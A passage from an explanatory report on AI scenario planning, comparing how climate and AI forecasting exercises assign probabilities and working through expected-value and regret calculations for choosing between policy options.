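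Climate researchers also tried two compromises. Webster and colleagues (2002) used economic modelling to build a set of emissions scenarios whose probabilities were known from the start. *Uncertainty ranges for the IPCC SRES scenarios* (2007) left the IPCC's stories without probabilities but estimated a range of emissions within each one. Researchers could apply the second approach to AI by describing a world of fast progress and estimating a range for unemployment within it, without estimating how likely fast progress is.

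AI exercises have used most of these approaches:

| Exercise | What has a probability |
|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Nothing, because likelihood was outside the project's scope |
| Centre for Future Generations | Nothing, though the team considered it |
| AI Pathways, by Metaculus and FLI | Answers to specific questions linked to the scenarios |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | Arrival dates and some details, but not the whole story |
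| Chicago Fed survey | Each vignette, and some outcomes if it comes true |

Schneider's argument for giving probabilities is stronger for AI in 2030 than it was for emissions in 2100. Experts can check a forecast for 2030 within four years and learn from their mistakes, and many of the relevant trends in computing power and investment are already under way. The case for leaving out probabilities is stronger for treaties, wars and laws, where a few people's decisions determine the outcome. A team could therefore give probabilities for how fast AI will improve and present government decisions as choices. The probabilities should be for broad categories, such as slow or rapid progress, rather than for complete stories.

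### When unlikely futures get equal space

Without probabilities, a set of scenarios can make a fringe possibility look as important as a likely one. The Centre for Future Generations chose scenarios that were diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible. A war over Taiwan gets about as much attention as a future in which Europeans have a choice of useful AI agents, so a busy official could easily conclude that they are about equally likely.

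Sarma and colleagues would accept some of this imbalance. They think planners should concentrate on plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and for which preparation is inadequate. A 5 per cent chance of losing control of AI may deserve more work than a 50 per cent chance of a mild slowdown. But someone still has to judge that the chance is 5 per cent and not one in a million, and calling a future "plausible" doesn't show how likely it is.

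Regret has the same problem, because it ignores probability. In the earlier example, the rapid future rules out option A, however unlikely that future is. Suppose the government believes slow progress has a 45 per cent chance, moderate progress 54 per cent and rapid progress 1 per cent. A's average score is then (0.45 × 10) + (0.54 × 6) + (0.01 × 0) = 7.7, and C's is 7.0. Choosing C means giving up 0.7 points on average to protect against a one-in-a-hundred event. That may be sensible if the event is a catastrophe, but officials ought to know that they are making this trade-off.

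Experts don't have to agree on exact probabilities to help with this decision. An organiser can work out the probability at which the decision would change, then ask experts whether the true figure is above or below it. If rapid progress has a 14 per cent chance, as the economists in the Chicago Fed survey estimated on average, A has a better average score than C only if the chance of slow progress is above 42.5 per cent. Experts who would never agree on a single figure for slow progress might all agree that it is below 40 per cent.

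The economists' average probability for slow progress was 38.6 per cent, which makes C the best choice by a small margin. But economists who gave slow progress 60 per cent would prefer A, unless they also gave rapid progress more than 28 per cent. Those who gave slow progress 17 per cent would not choose A, however they divided the remaining probability. Here the disagreement about probabilities is also a disagreement about policy, and adding more scenarios would not remove it.
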